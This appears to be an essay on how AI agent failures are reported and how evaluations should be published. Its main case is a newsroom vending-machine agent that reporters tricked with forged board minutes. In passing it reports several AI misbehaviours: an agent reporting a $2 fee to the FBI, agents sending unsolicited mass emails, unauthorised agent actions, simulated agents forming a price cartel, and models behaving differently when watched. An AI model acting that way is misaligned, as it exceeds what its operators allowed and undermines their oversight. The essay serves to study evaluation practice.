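After a week, Anthropic brought in a second version with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an AI chief executive. It held out for a while, until the first reporter produced forged board minutes suspending the chief executive's authority, and everything became free again.

Stern reported that Anthropic and Andon Labs thought the model might have lost track of its goals as its memory filled up. She also reported that Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's stress-testing team, said this version had fewer guardrails than the Claude that customers use. Anthropic had wanted hostile testers, and reported that in its own offices the agent had become much better at dealing with customers who acted in good faith. The newsroom test therefore shows that determined people could fool the agent, but gives little idea of how it would treat ordinary customers.

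Much of this disappeared in the retellings:

- FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025) quoted the story of the fake rule and assumed that Anthropic had known what would happen. Anthropic did want hostile testers, but neither account shows that it expected this result.
- Wilkins, in *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine*, wrote that the Journal had used Anthropic's "most advanced" model, and concluded that AI was "woefully underdeveloped" for real economic work. He didn't mention the older model in the first week or the reduced guardrails.
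- The Russian site m24.ru wrote that Claudius had forged the board document. A reporter had forged it, so the retelling turned a gullible agent into a dishonest one.
- The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, classed the episode as an unintentional failure after deployment. This is a strange label for losses that invited testers caused on purpose.

Reports differed even on the size of the loss. The Journal's headline put it at hundreds of dollars, while its article said that Claudius was at one point more than $1,000 in the red. The Journal later returned the PlayStation, which may explain the difference. Wilkins and m24.ru both gave the larger figure.

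The forgery error matters most because it changes the kind of failure. A company worried about gullible agents could require human approval for unusual requests, but an agent that forges documents would need much closer monitoring and might not be worth using.

Readers could also have got the opposite impression from the same project. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reported that Anthropic's own shops had become profitable. A month later, the Russian business daily Vedomosti still concluded from the 2025 trials that AI was not ready for this work. Both conclusions are defensible, since the shops made money with a lot of human help, but a reader who saw only one headline would have missed the evidence for the other.

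Later coverage did report progress, but not very accurately. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* described Claude Opus 4.6 as a major improvement that came "just over half a year" after the newsroom test. The gap was actually two or three months, so the article made progress look slower than it was. It also compared a real machine in a newsroom of hostile journalists with a simulation, in which Opus 4.6 finished with an average of just over $8,000.

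The closest thing to a repeat is probably the Fortune journalists' test of the agent Vendo. Vendo rejected a forged letter but faced only about a third as many testers. In the office shops, the failures had become less entertaining and less likely to make headlines. For example, Axel Backlund told Latent Space that Claudius bought something the AI chief executive had ordered it not to buy, because it hadn't read the message in time.

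### Old failures keep circulating

The story of an AI failure can keep circulating after newer models have replaced the one that failed. The best-known failure in Andon Labs' first simulation is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's report to the FBI about a $2 fee. In the Latent Space interview in spring 2026, Petersson said this had happened "ages ago" and that people had perhaps heard enough about it. Backlund said that newer models now get through the whole simulated year every time. The podcast's summary of the episode still opened with the FBI story.

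The story has some value. Backlund thought it showed that a long, crowded record of past events could make a model break down, and AI companies weren't yet training models for such long tasks. That was a reason to fix the problem in 2025, but someone should test a 2026 model for the same weakness rather than distrust it because of the story.

Evaluators could reduce this problem with little effort by keeping a dated page for each well-known failure. They would list the model and how many attempts people made, and add a line whenever a newer model faced the same test. Careful journalists could check the page, though others might still ignore it.

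### How people judge AI from its errors

*Algorithm aversion* (Dietvorst and colleagues, 2015) is the classic evidence that people overreact to machine errors. Participants watched a statistical model, a person, both or neither make forecasts, then chose whose future forecasts to bet on. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person. *Human aversion?* (2025) sums up the finding as people penalising algorithms for mistakes they forgive in humans.

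Later work suggests that people's reaction depends on the circumstances. According to *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026), people accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can adjust it even slightly. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites evidence that people quickly lose trust in an algorithm after even a minor error, and more so when the algorithm presents itself as an expert. If this holds for today's AI models, advertising a model as an expert makes its silly mistakes more damaging to trust. Other experiments found the opposite tendency, "algorithm appreciation", in which people trust computers too much.

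In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public rejected correct AI advice 45.1% of the time, and people at the US military academy at West Point did so 44.4% of the time. Military training evidently made little difference. But these figures alone don't show that people rejected the advice because it came from AI, since they might have rejected a human adviser's just as often.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, and earned 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The last column below gives the average reward if the tool kept succeeding at the rate they had seen.

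| Errors in ten attempts | Average bid | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

People bid less after seeing more errors, but their bids fell by only six cents from the top row to the bottom, while the expected reward fell by 20 cents. Participants may have started out sceptical, disliked risk or doubted their own ability to write instructions for the tool, but they don't seem to have panicked over a few mistakes.

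Anthis and colleagues had also expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones. Bids were 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring about stories like the $1 Cybertruck, in which an AI gets something obvious wrong. But participants saw all ten attempts and a summary of the error rate, while a newspaper reader sees a single failure. The experiment suggests that people can cope with failures when they know how often they happen, information that most failure stories omit.

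In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how far people generalise from one answer. Respondents estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then estimated again. The team collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, the changes were consistent enough for a program to predict them from the text of the questions.

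People can still generalise wrongly from what they see a model do. In an example adapted from Vafa and colleagues, a test has ten questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. Model A can do only the arithmetic and scores 33%. Model B can do everything except single-variable calculus and scores 67%. People may correctly learn to trust A only with arithmetic, so every answer they get from it is right. If they see B solve a multivariable problem, they may trust it with all 30 questions, and a third of its answers will be wrong. B still gives more right answers, so it is the worse choice only where a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

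Vafa and colleagues found this pattern in their data. When mistakes mattered a lot, people did worse with the largest models, such as GPT-4, because a short interaction had made them overconfident. The models are old now, but the result is a good argument for publishing failures. Describing where a capable model goes wrong could correct the overconfidence that its successes create. Reporting only that AI failed at running a shop would not, because most people rightly wouldn't connect that failure to the calculus question.

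Researchers disagree less about how much people should trust AI than about how to achieve that level of trust. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) argues that people's trust should match a system's reliability rather than simply be high, because people who trust an AI too much can do worse than either they or the AI would alone. It also notes that the order in which people see errors affects how much they rely on a system. According to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), how people adjust their trust over repeated, open-ended conversations with a chatbot "remains unknown". None of these experiments tested news stories, so applying their results to press coverage is an inference.

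### AI Village

Evaluators can avoid picking out the vivid failures by publishing everything. The organisation AI Digest comes close to this with AI Village, where the public can watch a group of AI agents work together on open-ended goals. Each agent has its own computer, and they talk to each other in a group chat. Their first goal, in 2025, was to raise money for charity.

A score for that goal would be the amount raised, which would leave out how the agents spent their time, divided the work and affected other people. Such a score can hide behaviour like the attempt to send hundreds of unsolicited emails, which Kapoor and colleagues cite, or even reward it if the emails help with the goal. Viewers can also see the long stretches when nothing remarkable happens, so they have some basis for judging how unusual an incident was.

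Few people will watch for that long, and the emails are what outsiders mention. The record is also a poor basis for ranking models, because the agents influence each other and their goals change. It is most useful to someone who has heard an anecdote and wants to check what came before and after it.

### Why publish a failure?

Developers and evaluators publish failures for several reasons, which often overlap. Andon Labs says it wants to expose safety problems before they cause widespread harm. Attention also helps its business, and a funny failure helps attract it. Almost nobody noticed Vending-Bench in its first couple of months, until a stranger's post about it went viral around Easter 2025. Backlund advises new evaluators to publish something useful and get some attention, because an AI company will then probably be interested.

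Anthropic had something to gain from the newsroom test too. Stern saw a complete disaster, but Graham saw a road map for fixes and told her that earlier models would have done far worse. A developer loses little by disclosing a failure that is charming, cheap and easy to present as a step towards something better. Anthropic's disclosure isn't dishonest for that reason, but it is weak evidence of candour.

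Disclosures are more convincing when they hurt the company making them. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026), Anthropic reported unauthorised actions by its own agents and paused some training and evaluations. The disclosure invited scrutiny, and the pauses slowed its work. But customers and investors can also take a report of dangerous conduct as a sign that the model is powerful, so publicity can't be ruled out as a motive.

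Without settling the motive, readers can judge the report by checking whether it includes results that are awkward for the publisher or its customers. Andon Labs' note on Opus 4.8 passes this check reasonably well, because it plainly reports that a new model from Anthropic, an early customer, did much worse than the previous one.

### Open tests and private tests

The strongest objection to detailed publication is that the test can't be reliably reused. Once tasks and answers are online, they can enter the training data of later models, and an agent with web access can look them up during the test. Published failures have the same problem. If a future shop agent rejects forged board minutes, it may have become harder to fool, or may just have learned this trick from the Journal's story.

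A private test avoids much of this, but outsiders then have to trust the evaluator because they can't check for wrong answers, unfair graders or tasks that no longer resemble the work they are meant to represent. Private tests also aren't completely secret, because an evaluator who tests a model on the developer's servers has to send it the questions. There is no good evidence of how much secrecy slows saturation, since Akhtar and colleagues' sample had only four private benchmarks.

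The main danger in publishing a test of ability is that the answers leak. It matters less if the model recognises the test, since a model that completes a hard task under observation has still shown that it can do it. Kapoor and colleagues gave this as one reason for telling their agent that they were evaluating it. They also expected future agents to find published descriptions of their experiments. In tests of conduct, however, recognition is the main danger, because a model that behaves well when it knows someone is watching may not do so otherwise. Evaluators therefore have more reason to keep the scenarios of conduct tests secret, even when there are no answers to leak.

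The best approach for most tests seems to be publishing a sample of tasks with full transcripts and keeping the rest private. If later models improve much more on the published tasks than on the private ones, a likely reason is that the published tasks were in their training data. An independent auditor could check the private tasks for errors, and the evaluator could release them with their transcripts once it retires the test. The transcripts will be from old models by then, so the evaluator should label them with the models' names and dates.
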